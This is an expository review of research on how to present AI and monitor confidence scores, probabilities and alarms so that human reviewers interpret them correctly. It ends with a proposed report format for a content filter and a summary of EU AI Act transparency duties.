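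*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared people who saw only an AI's answer with people who also saw the probability it gave each option. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. On visual puzzles, the people who saw probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, the highest of any group, but not significantly higher than the groups that saw AI answers in other forms. On questions from a law school admission test, people who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer (47.0% and 48.5%). With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

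The probabilities for the visual puzzles contained information that people failed to use. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was much higher than the second-highest and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule was right 69.5% of the time when applied to the same people's responses. They devised this test after the experiment, so the rule's advantage might be smaller on new puzzles.

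### Does calibration matter less than it seems?

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained one model to forecast rain and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, then recalibrated both. This cut the ECE from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans. In the first experiment, 150 people saw forecasts for 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played loan officers and earned or lost a few cents on each decision. Participants in both experiments saw the outcome after each case.

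People trusted the calibrated and uncalibrated models about equally, and their decisions correlated about equally with each model's predictions. Nizri and colleagues conclude that calibration alone doesn't necessarily lead people to base their decisions on a model's predictions.

That is a reasonable conclusion about influence, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the decisions. Correlation measures whether people's ratings rise and fall with the forecasts, and recalibration mostly stretches or squeezes the forecasts without changing their order. Someone who responds to every forecast in proportion would therefore show almost the same correlation with either model, but would cancel too many activities if the uncalibrated model predicted rain too often. The paper doesn't compare how often people cancelled on days that turned out wet, or how much the loan officers earned with each model.

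One change did increase the correlation. Prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, $w(p)$ is the weight that people give it, and $\gamma$ measures the distortion. Nizri and colleagues took a $\gamma$ of 0.71 from an earlier survey of Americans. At that value, people treat 90% as 79% and 10% as 17%. They reversed this distortion before showing people the forecasts, so a calibrated 80% appeared as a number above 90%. In both experiments, people's decisions then correlated significantly more strongly with the calibrated model's forecasts. The higher correlation may be partly because more extreme numbers are easier to act on, and it doesn't mean that the decisions were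 better.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) gives stronger evidence that exaggerating an AI's confidence can help. In Nizri and colleagues' summary of the paper, people made more accurate final decisions on several tasks when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This fits the finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. If someone treats a stated 90% as 80%, showing them 90% when the true chance is 80% leads them to the right decision.

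This finding is harder to reconcile with the city-photo experiment, in which an overconfident AI reduced people's gains. The effect of exaggerated confidence probably depends on who is using the score. It can help people who underweight good advice, but it hurts those who already give it enough weight. A review team is likely to include both, so a single adjustment to the scores can't suit everyone.

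Exaggeration also works only as long as people don't notice it. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials, so reviewers with good feedback would presumably learn to undo the adjustment. Anyone who used the same scores for another purpose, such as setting a threshold or estimating how many messages are harmful, would get wrong results unless they knew about the adjustment. Li and colleagues also object that a developer who is allowed to adjust confidence to improve people's decisions could adjust it to steer them into choices that harm them.

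## Which ways of stating uncertainty do people read correctly?

A developer can also keep the same number and change how the monitor displays it. The filter's 0.90 could appear as a count of similar messages, a word such as "likely", a range or a picture. Most experiments on these formats measured whether people understood them, and only a few measured whether people made better decisions.

### Counts of cases

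In the example of the two-score filter, 1% of messages are harmful, and the filter gives 0.90 to 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Readers need a formula to work out from these percentages that 8% of the messages scoring 0.90 break the policy. With counts, they only need to add two numbers. Out of 10,000 messages, 90 harmful and 990 harmless ones score 0.90, so 90 out of 1,080 break the policy.

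Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. For *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf to work out, for four diagnostic tests, how likely a patient with a positive result was to have the disease. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when they received the information as probabilities and in 46% when they received it as natural frequencies.

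Counts help in this way only if they keep the base rate. "The filter gives 0.90 to 90 of every 100 harmful messages and 10 of every 100 harmless ones" also uses whole numbers, but it leaves out how rare harmful messages are. Anyone who compares the 90 with the 10 will conclude that nine out of ten flagged messages are harmful. Loose use of the term "natural frequencies" has confused researchers too. In 2011, one medical review concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, while another article said they were not the best format for explaining the benefits and harms of treatments. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) traces the contradiction to different definitions of the term.

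Most people do worse than the 48 physicians. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, on average across the full meta-analysis, 4% of answers were right with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three quarters were still wrong in the better format.

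Weber and colleagues examined participants' mistakes and found that many participants had turned the counts back into percentages. They then needed a harder formula, which they could have avoided by keeping the counts. Weber and colleagues suspect that schools are partly responsible, because students spend years calculating with probabilities and come to see them as the proper method. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

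Training can help more than changing the format alone. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a course for 160 gynecologists. At first, 21% could work out what a positive mammogram meant. After they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could. A review, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), adds that training and visual aids also improve results when the problem stays in percentages.

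Without such help, most physicians still misinterpret percentages. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The scoring also took confidence into account, and the average score was negative because confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones.

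All these experiments tested whether people could calculate the answer. A monitor can do the calculation and display the result: "Of every 100 messages with this score, about 8 broke the policy." The 76% failure rate doesn't apply to that sentence, because the reader has nothing to work out. But the experiments don't show that "8 of every 100" is clearer than "8%" when the reader is given the result. The sentence's main advantage may be that it names the reference class (messages with this score), which rain forecasts leave out.

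### Words such as "likely" and "high risk"

Words seem friendlier than numbers and avoid false precision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a set of phrases with official probability ranges. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested these phrases on 223 people from a university community. Participants read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them reworded, and estimated the probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some saw the official range printed beside each phrase. The others saw only the phrase, although about half of them could open a table of the official ranges.

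| Phrase | Official meaning | Median estimate, phrase only | Median estimate, range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When participants saw only the phrase, their median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Estimates also varied widely around the medians, and a quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Overall, 53% of estimates fell outside the official range when participants saw only the phrase, compared with 41% when the range appeared beside it.

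The problem also appears outside American universities. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, FERN's news report on the survey, 27% of people read the phrases as the IPCC meant them, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers. Printing a range beside the phrase therefore helps, but even with the range, most people in the survey didn't read the phrases as intended. One of the researchers said that people's opinions affect how they read the phrases. The 2009 experiment found no consistent link between people's estimates and their attitudes to climate change, so that explanation is uncertain.

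Two people may each use a word consistently but mean different things by it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person for whom "likely" always means at least a 50% chance and another for whom it means at least 75%. Neither has any reason to notice the difference. Official definitions also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the IPCC, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% to NATO.

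The event can be as vague as the probability. Participants in the 2009 experiment read "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suggest that this may be because nobody had defined an extreme night, though the sentences differed in other ways. Reviewers can similarly disagree about both words in a label such as "likely harmful".

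Organisations usually choose the cutoffs and expect readers to learn them. Budescu proposes basing the cutoffs on what people already mean by each phrase. He and his colleagues used the survey's American responses to find the cutoffs that matched best, then checked them against the British and Australian responses. About 40% of those responses agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. That is still poor agreement, but a company whose filter rates messages "low", "medium" or "high" could survey its own reviewers in the same way.

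A label such as "high risk" can leave out how likely an event is. Before a trial, a judge may have to decide whether to release a defendant whom a scoring tool has labelled "high risk" for violence. Suppose that 2% of all released defendants are arrested for a violent crime before their trial, compared with 8% of those with the label. The label is accurate as a comparison, because the group has four times the usual risk. But a judge who takes it to mean "will probably be violent" could detain everyone in the group, even though 92 out of 100 would not have been arrested for violence. *Verbal probabilities* reports that people's readings of ambiguous probability words depend on how severe the outcome is, so "high risk" of violence might not suggest the same number as "high risk" of missing a court date. The judge would need the 8%, the 2% and a definition of the event, including whether an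 arrest is enough to count.

### Numerical ranges

The 8% is an estimate. If reviewers have opened 1,080 messages with this score and found 90 violations, the true rate is probably between 7% and 10%. If they have opened only 12 and found one, the best estimate is still 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from almost zero to 38%. A range would show the difference. People often worry that admitting uncertainty makes readers trust the number less.

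van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, examined this worry in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version gave only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added in words that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the words. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who wrote the report, whereas the words slightly reduced it.

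The researchers then ran a version on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some saw that unemployment had risen to "3.9%", and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain but trusted it about as much. Across the four online experiments, ranges reduced trust in the number a little, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for explicit statements in words. Words may reduce trust more because they don't show how large the error could be. The unemployment figure was uncertain by only about 5% either way, but readers couldn't tell that from "somewhat". A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that reactions vary between countries, so these British results may not hold everywhere.

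An estimate based on 12 messages deserves less trust than one based on 1,080, so a good format should lower a reviewer's trust in the first, not keep it high. Ranges may not do this. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide, but the width made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was.

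Budescu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that readers are "highly sensitive" to the width of a range. Their participants saw either wide or narrow ranges beside the IPCC's phrases and then marked the lowest and highest values the IPCC might have meant. For "very likely", the gap between the two marks was 23 percentage points with the wide ranges and 11 with the narrow ones. But this task mostly asked people to reproduce what was on the screen. People can probably read the two ends of a range correctly without knowing whether the gap between them is large for that kind of number. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly note that their participants had no context for judging the width.

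### Quantile dotplots

A range gives two endpoints but doesn't show how likely the values between them are. People usually draw a full forecast as a density curve, which is highest where outcomes are most likely. To get a probability from it, the reader has to judge what share of the area under the curve lies to one side of a line, which is hard to do by eye.

Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When(ish) is My Bus?*, replaced the area with dots that people can count. They call the result a quantile dotplot. To build one with $n$ dots, the designer starts from the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$, where $F(t)$ is the chance that the bus arrives within $t$ minutes, and places dot $i$ at

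$$t_i = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)$$

With ten dots, the first goes where the chance that the bus has arrived reaches 5%, the second where it reaches 15%, and so on up to 95%. Each dot stands for a 1 in 10 chance. If the forecast is a bell curve centred on 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the dots, rounded to whole minutes, go at 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15, with the two at 10 stacked. A rider who would reach the stop after eight and a half minutes can count three dots to the left of that time and estimate a 3 in 10 chance of missing the bus, close to the exact figure of 31%.

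Kay and colleagues had 541 people, most of them users of a Seattle bus app, estimate the chance that a bus would arrive by a given time from different pictures. Dotplots made people's estimates modestly more consistent than density curves did, reducing the variance by a factor of about 1.15. The experiment didn't test whether this would help people catch more buses.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, ran a large online experiment in which participants used one of several displays to decide when to leave for a simulated bus. Participants could earn more by waiting less. With a dotplot of 50 dots, they earned on average 97% of what the best possible strategy would have earned. This was 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time (the true gain was probably between 2 and 8 points),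 and their decisions were also more consistent.

Simpler formats didn't always do better. A plot of the cumulative distribution, a rising curve that earlier researchers had thought too difficult for the public, did nearly as well as dotplots. Sentences stating the chance of arrival did worse, and how well they worked depended on which probability the designers chose. A sentence about an 80% chance is of little use to someone who can't risk being late more than one time in twenty, but a dotplot lets each reader choose their own level of risk.

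Dotplots suit quantities that can take many values, such as minutes. A message either breaks the policy or doesn't, so the 8% could be shown more simply as a grid of 100 squares with eight filled in. A dotplot could still help the manager of a review team by showing how many violations tomorrow's queue might contain. If 2 of 20 dots lay beyond what the team could handle, the manager would see about a 10% chance of falling behind.

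### When readers lack time or feedback

People in these experiments had a single task and a reason to read the display. A reviewer with hundreds of messages to get through may barely look at it. One could object that no format will help someone who has no time to use it and never learns whether they used it well.

The bus experiment partly supports this objection. After each decision, participants saw when the bus came, and their decisions with the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the experiment. That improvement is as large as the dotplot's average advantage over a single predicted time. People who never saw the outcome would probably have gained less from the dotplot.

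Time is a less serious obstacle, because a good format can save it. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021) gave 111 medical students four diagnostic problems and looked at speed as well as accuracy. Tree diagrams made the students more efficient. In such a tree, 10,000 messages would branch into 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless ones, and each branch would split again by score, so readers would see the 90 and the 990 without having to calculate them.

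Recent work on AI systems further supports the objection. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that used a picture to show nursing experts how uncertain its suggestions were. Only five of the 44 comments about the picture or its explanation were positive, and participants repeatedly questioned whether it was useful in practice. A note on how to read the picture didn't change this. In the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, the format of the confidence indicator also made no clear difference to accuracy ratings.

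Long chatbot answers add another difficulty because some parts can be more uncertain than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty shown for a whole answer, for each step of the reasoning and for each token. It argues that a single figure can hide important differences and that finer detail can overwhelm the reader. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers who notice the doubtful passages must still decide which ones to check in the time they have.

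Even with the plainest format, a reviewer can understand "about 8 of every 100 broke the policy" and still not know whether to block the message. At odds of 1 to 11, blocking is the better choice only if letting a harmful message through is more than 11 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The company can settle that ratio in advance and give reviewers the resulting rule along with the count. But it can display a count only if someone has checked what happened to earlier messages with the same score.

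## What should a monitor report to the people who oversee it?

Pilots and control-room operators have long worked with automated monitors, most of which sound an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold. Designers tend to set the threshold low so that the system misses few emergencies, but this also produces many false alarms. After enough false alarms, operators respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Researchers have seen it with alarms that were right less than half the time. In the filter's queue, only 8% of the messages that score 0.90 break the policy, which is far below that level.

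People who have learned that only one alarm in twelve is real are partly sensible not to treat each one as an emergency, but they may give the real one the same quick glance as the other eleven. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey describe a known remedy in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, which is to give operators information for checking each alarm. Reviewers already have the message itself, but reading it carefully takes time away from the rest of the queue.

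### False alarms and misses

An operator can depend on an alarm in two ways, which alarm researchers call compliance (acting when it sounds) and reliance (doing other work while it is silent). In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. The gauge left that range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 48 of the 80 trials. The students knew in advance whether to expect false alarms or misses. The detection score in the table shows how well they told failures from normal readings, with 0 meaning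 no better than guessing.

| Alarm | Failures it signalled (of 40) | False alarms (in 40 normal trials) | Students' detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 |

Students whose system was prone to false alarms went along with 35% of them and did worse than students with no alarm. Students whose system was prone to misses mostly did the job themselves and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

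The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so students could have safely ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even in normal trials, when the alarm stayed silent, they held the ball less steadily than the group with the perfect alarm, so they were probably still watching the gauge. The false alarms had apparently made them distrust the silence too. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) reports the same asymmetry. False alarms affected people's trust in both alerts and silence, while their response to alerts stayed fairly stable regardless of how reliable the silence was.

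Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage overall performance more than misses. Their evidence is the detection score, because how well students controlled the ball did not differ clearly between the two faulty alarms. Each group had only seven or eight students, and missing a failure had no serious consequences. The result is a reason to count the harm from false alarms when choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show that misses matter less.

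Also, unlike these students, who could look at the gauge whenever they doubted the silence, reviewers see the messages that the filter passed only if someone arranges it.

### When does a graded alarm beat a yes-or-no one?

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alarm that told operators how likely an event was instead of only switching on or off. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. Based on only four participants, they concluded that such likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load.

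In a later experiment, 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies, which required doing a subtraction within 15 seconds, and every 8 seconds they decided whether to repair a container that might be faulty. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each wrong decision about a container. Half of the participants had a yes-or-no alarm with a green and a red light. The other half had a graded alarm that gave as many alerts but showed red only for the strongest signals and amber for the other alerts. Fourteen of every 16 red alerts from the graded alarm were right.

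People with the graded alarm trusted it more, acted on its red alerts more often and did better at both tasks. Some participants could also open a picture that showed whether a container was faulty. This improved their repair decisions with either alarm, but it reduced the number of correct orders only for those with the yes-or-no alarm, presumably because they had to check both reliable and unreliable red alerts.

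These participants had first practised on 60 containers with feedback, so they had learned how often red and amber were right. Reviewers would need the same kind of practice. The position of the thresholds also matters. Clark, Peyton and Bustamante found in 2009 that a graded alarm with a low first threshold did no better than a yes-or-no alarm that tended to miss events.

A simple calculation shows when a middle level is worth having. Suppose that wrongly blocking a message costs 1, letting a harmful one through costs $L$, and having a reviewer read it costs $r$. Assume for simplicity that reading always reveals the truth. If the chance of harm is $p$, passing the message costs $pL$ on average, blocking it costs $1-p$, and reading it costs $r$. The cheapest choice is then

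$$\text{pass if } p < \frac{r}{L}, \qquad \text{read if } \frac{r}{L} < p < 1 - r, \qquad \text{block if } p > 1 - r$$

With $L = 5$ and $r = 0.1$, the company should pass messages below 2%, have people read those between 2% and 90%, and block those above 90%. These ranges correspond to the green, amber and red levels of a graded alarm. If the cost of reading, $r$, exceeded 5/6, reading would never be the cheapest choice, and a single threshold at a probability of 1/6 would be enough.

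A graded alarm is most useful when checking is a small burden compared with a mistake, and when its levels differ in how often they are right. The two-score filter has no red level. Its 0.90 corresponds to 8%, which is high enough to justify reading the message, and its 0.10 corresponds to about 0.1%, which is low enough to let it pass. Labeling its 0.90 messages red would lead reviewers to expect a rate higher than 8%.

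### How likely is it, and how good is the evidence?

An amber light doesn't show how much evidence supports it. US intelligence analysts and climate scientists have tried to separate how likely something is from how well founded that estimate is.

*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets rules for analysts across the US intelligence agencies. It defines seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). An analyst's confidence is separate from likelihood and can rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

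*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells climate scientists how to report confidence separately from likelihood. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to judge their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Likelihood is a probability, but "confidence should not be interpreted probabilistically". The guidance generally reserves likelihoods for findings with high or very high confidence, and it tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. A filter that gives 0.5 to a message unlike anything in its training data breaks the second rule, because a reviewer can't distinguish that 0.5 from a well-supported even chance.

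Readers still confuse likelihood with confidence. NIU (2024), a National Intelligence University paper with information up to April 2019, recounts decades of attempts to separate them. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the judgement and letters for the sources, then dropped the scheme. Senior officials later complained that they couldn't follow assessments that combined likelihood and confidence. The ban on combining them in one sentence did not end the confusion. One analyst suspected that the agencies were trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

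NIU argues that probability and confidence are distinct but not fully separable. It says it is nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgement. This is right for a claim that needs strong evidence, but not for every extreme probability. A randomly chosen message to the chatbot has a 99% chance of being harmless, even if nobody has read it. The base rate is well established, but there is no evidence about that particular message.

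Even the people who write climate reports confuse the scale for likelihood with the scale for confidence. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022), experts contributing to the panel's reports gave the range of probabilities they thought a phrase stood for. When "likely" came with "high confidence", 50% of their ranges fell within the official one, compared with only 18% when it came with "medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. Medium confidence moved the ends of their ranges towards 50%.

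For a rare event, that pull is in the wrong direction. Suppose a monitor reports an 8% chance of harm with "medium confidence" and the reviewer raises it to 20%. If the evidence about the message is weak and the 8% doesn't yet allow for this, the estimate should move down towards the base rate of 1%.

Members of the public may not know what to do with a confidence level. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, showed participants descriptions of overseas military operations and analysts' judgements about them. Numerical ranges, whether in the text or in a table, helped people interpret the probability phrases but not the confidence levels. In the third experiment, with 510 people, Duke also explained where the analyst's uncertainty came from, and people's willingness to approve an operation then matched the confidence level better. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty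 in national security intelligence*, note that few studies have examined how intelligence professionals interpret these terms.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, think the word "confidence" causes trouble because it combines several things, which they separate into how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate might change with further work. They gave 223 national security professionals three hypothetical decisions. In one, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a compound at 60% or 75%. The analysts also said that they had little or much reliable evidence, that they disagreed a little or a lot, and that more investigation could or could not substantially change their view. The researchers varied each statement at random.

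All three statements affected how the professionals judged the decisions. The statement about further work had the most effect where it should, on whether they wanted to gather more information before acting. That effect was twice as large as its effect on any other answer. The experiment doesn't show that they gave each statement the right weight, and three short scenarios are easier than a full day of decisions. Still, both studies favour plain statements about the evidence over a label such as "medium confidence".

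### A report for the 0.90 message

Suppose the company has used the two-score filter for a month, and reviewers have read every message that scored 0.90. The monitor could then replace the bare number with this report:

| Field | What the reviewer sees | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The message breaks the content policy, in the judgement of two people who read it without seeing a score | Reading the number as severity or as a share of the text |
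| Similar past cases | Of 1,080 messages with this score, 90 broke the policy and 990 did not: about 8 in 100, with a plausible range of 7 to 10 | Reading 0.90 as a 90% chance |
| Population and date | 10,000 messages in English to this chatbot, November 2026 | Applying a rate from test data or from last year |
| Severity if it does break the policy | 4 out of 5: could help someone cause serious injury | Putting blatant insults ahead of less certain but more dangerous requests |
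| What the monitor could not see | Earlier messages in the conversation and an attached image | Assuming that the system has already checked everything |
| Model version | Filter 4.2, in use since 1 November | Relying on experience with an older version |
| Proposed action | Read the message and the conversation. Do not block on the score alone | Treating a flag as a verdict |

The event has to be specific enough for someone to check later whether it happened. ODNI requires the same of analysts, because a vague judgement can't be tested for accuracy. Even with a clear policy, reviewers will disagree about some messages. If two reviewers agreed that 70 of the 1,080 messages broke the policy but disagreed about another 40, the count could be anywhere from 70 to 110, depending on how the company settles ties. That range is about as wide as the one from chance variation, and reading more messages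 won't narrow it unless the company clarifies the policy.

The count includes the 990 harmless messages because wording affects how people react to a risk. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both sides of a probability, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. The report no longer needs to include the score of 0.90. Developers can keep it in a log because they need it to set thresholds and check calibration.

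Someone also has to choose which past cases to compare the message with. If the message is fiction, past fiction with the same score may be more relevant, but if reviewers have seen only 12 such messages, the rate is far less certain. The report could show the counts for both fiction and all messages at that score. The company should decide in advance which groups to use, so that a reviewer or manager can't pick whichever count supports the decision they prefer.

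A monitor should report severity separately from likelihood because severity changes what the reviewer should do. Suppose reading a message is a tenth as bad as wrongly blocking one. If missing a minor violation is as bad as a wrongful block ($L = 1$), the reviewer should read only messages with at least a 10% chance of a violation, so a message with an 8% chance should pass unread. If a miss were 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, reading would be worthwhile from a chance of 0.2%. Multiplying likelihood and severity into one "risk score" would hide whether a violation is likely but minor or unlikely but severe. If a model assigns the severity, reviewers have to check that rating against their own judgements too.

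The line on what the monitor could not see serves the same purpose as a confidence level. It gives the reviewer the cause of the uncertainty, as in Duke's third experiment, and what might resolve it. If the monitor has not read the conversation, the reviewer has a good reason to spend another minute on the message, but if the policy is ambiguous, rereading the message won't settle the question.

After an update, the counts from the old version no longer apply. The developer can get new counts by running the new version on stored messages that people have already judged, provided those include some that the old version passed. Until then, the field should read "no past cases for this version". ODNI likewise requires analysts to explain when a judgement differs from what they published before.

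Seven fields per message are a lot for a reviewer with hundreds of messages to read. The event, population, date and version are usually the same for the whole queue, so they can appear once at the top of the screen. That leaves four lines for each message. The research supports each part separately, but a company would still have to test whether its reviewers understand the whole report and make better decisions with it.

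### The audits behind the report

The count of violations among messages that score 0.90 is reliable only if reviewers read all of those messages or a random sample. If they read only the ones that look worst, they will overestimate the share of violations. Estimating the base rate and the number of misses requires auditing messages that the filter passed.

Such audits require a lot of reading when misses are rare. To find about ten harmful messages among those that the two-score filter passes, reviewers would have to read about 9,000, or about a month's worth, and the true miss rate could still be about half or twice their estimate. A company could spread this work over many months, but it would then take longer to notice a sudden change.

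With a filter that gives a full range of scores, reviewers can concentrate on messages just below the threshold. Suppose they read 1 in 20 of those and 1 in 1,000 of the messages with very low scores. Each harmful message they find has to count for 20 or 1,000 messages accordingly. Three finds near the threshold and one among the very low scores would give an estimate of

$$3 \times 20 + 1 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}060 \text{ missed messages}$$

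This estimate is extremely uncertain because almost all of it comes from a single message. Sampling near the threshold finds ordinary mistakes efficiently, but it can't replace a random sample of the messages the filter classified as harmless with high confidence.

It helps to mix audit messages into the normal queue unmarked, so that reviewers don't know which answer the filter gave and judge them by the same standard as flagged messages. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study could check a gauge when they doubted the absence of an alarm, and regular audits give reviewers a similar check.

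### Showing only an action, hiding the number or abstaining

A monitor could display only "read", "block" or "pass". This is quick, and it spares reviewers a calculation that a computer does better. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment on visual puzzles, a simple rule for when to accept the AI's answer outperformed the people who saw its probabilities. Showing only the action works well if the harm from each kind of mistake is the same for every message and the company has estimated that harm properly.

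Reporting only the action works less well when the reviewer has information that the monitor lacks. Someone who recognises a message as part of a chemistry lesson needs to know whether "block" is based on a 91% chance or a 99.9% chance before deciding to override it. Reporting only the action also hides changes, so reviewers wouldn't see if the rate behind "read" fell from 8% to 1%. For routine cases, the monitor can show the action first, with the count available beneath it.

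Hiding the number makes most sense while the reviewer is forming an opinion. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities while reading an X-ray tended to count the same evidence twice. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that climate authors write down their own assessments before a group discussion, since groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. A reviewer could likewise record a judgement before seeing the number.

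This order also produces cleaner labels for the next month's counts, but it takes longer. It can't entirely remove the monitor's influence, because reviewers can infer that a message in the queue was flagged. Mixing in unmarked audit messages weakens that clue. The company could require a first judgement only for severe cases and a random share of the rest.

A monitor can also abstain, giving no estimate and passing the case to a person. It should abstain when there are too few similar past cases, when the input is outside what it can handle, or when equally good models disagree widely. The display should then read "no estimate" and give the reason, because a score of 0.5 would wrongly imply that the evidence supports that number.

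Abstaining on uncertain cases helps more when a monitor's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. In Hu's tests, handing people the half of the texts on which a model was least confident would have cut one model's error rate on the rest by about half, but another's by only about a fifth. The second model's confident mistakes would have remained.

Every abstention also creates work for reviewers. If the two-score filter abstained on 500 of the messages it now passes each month, the review queue would grow from 1,080 to 1,580. The company would have to decide in advance what happens to a message when no reviewer is free, since both holding it and letting it through have drawbacks. It should also check whether users of some languages wait longer, because a filter trained on little text in a language will abstain more often on messages in that language.

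### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 of the 2024 text requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where relevant, how to interpret its output.

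Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate for police and border authorities can exempt them.

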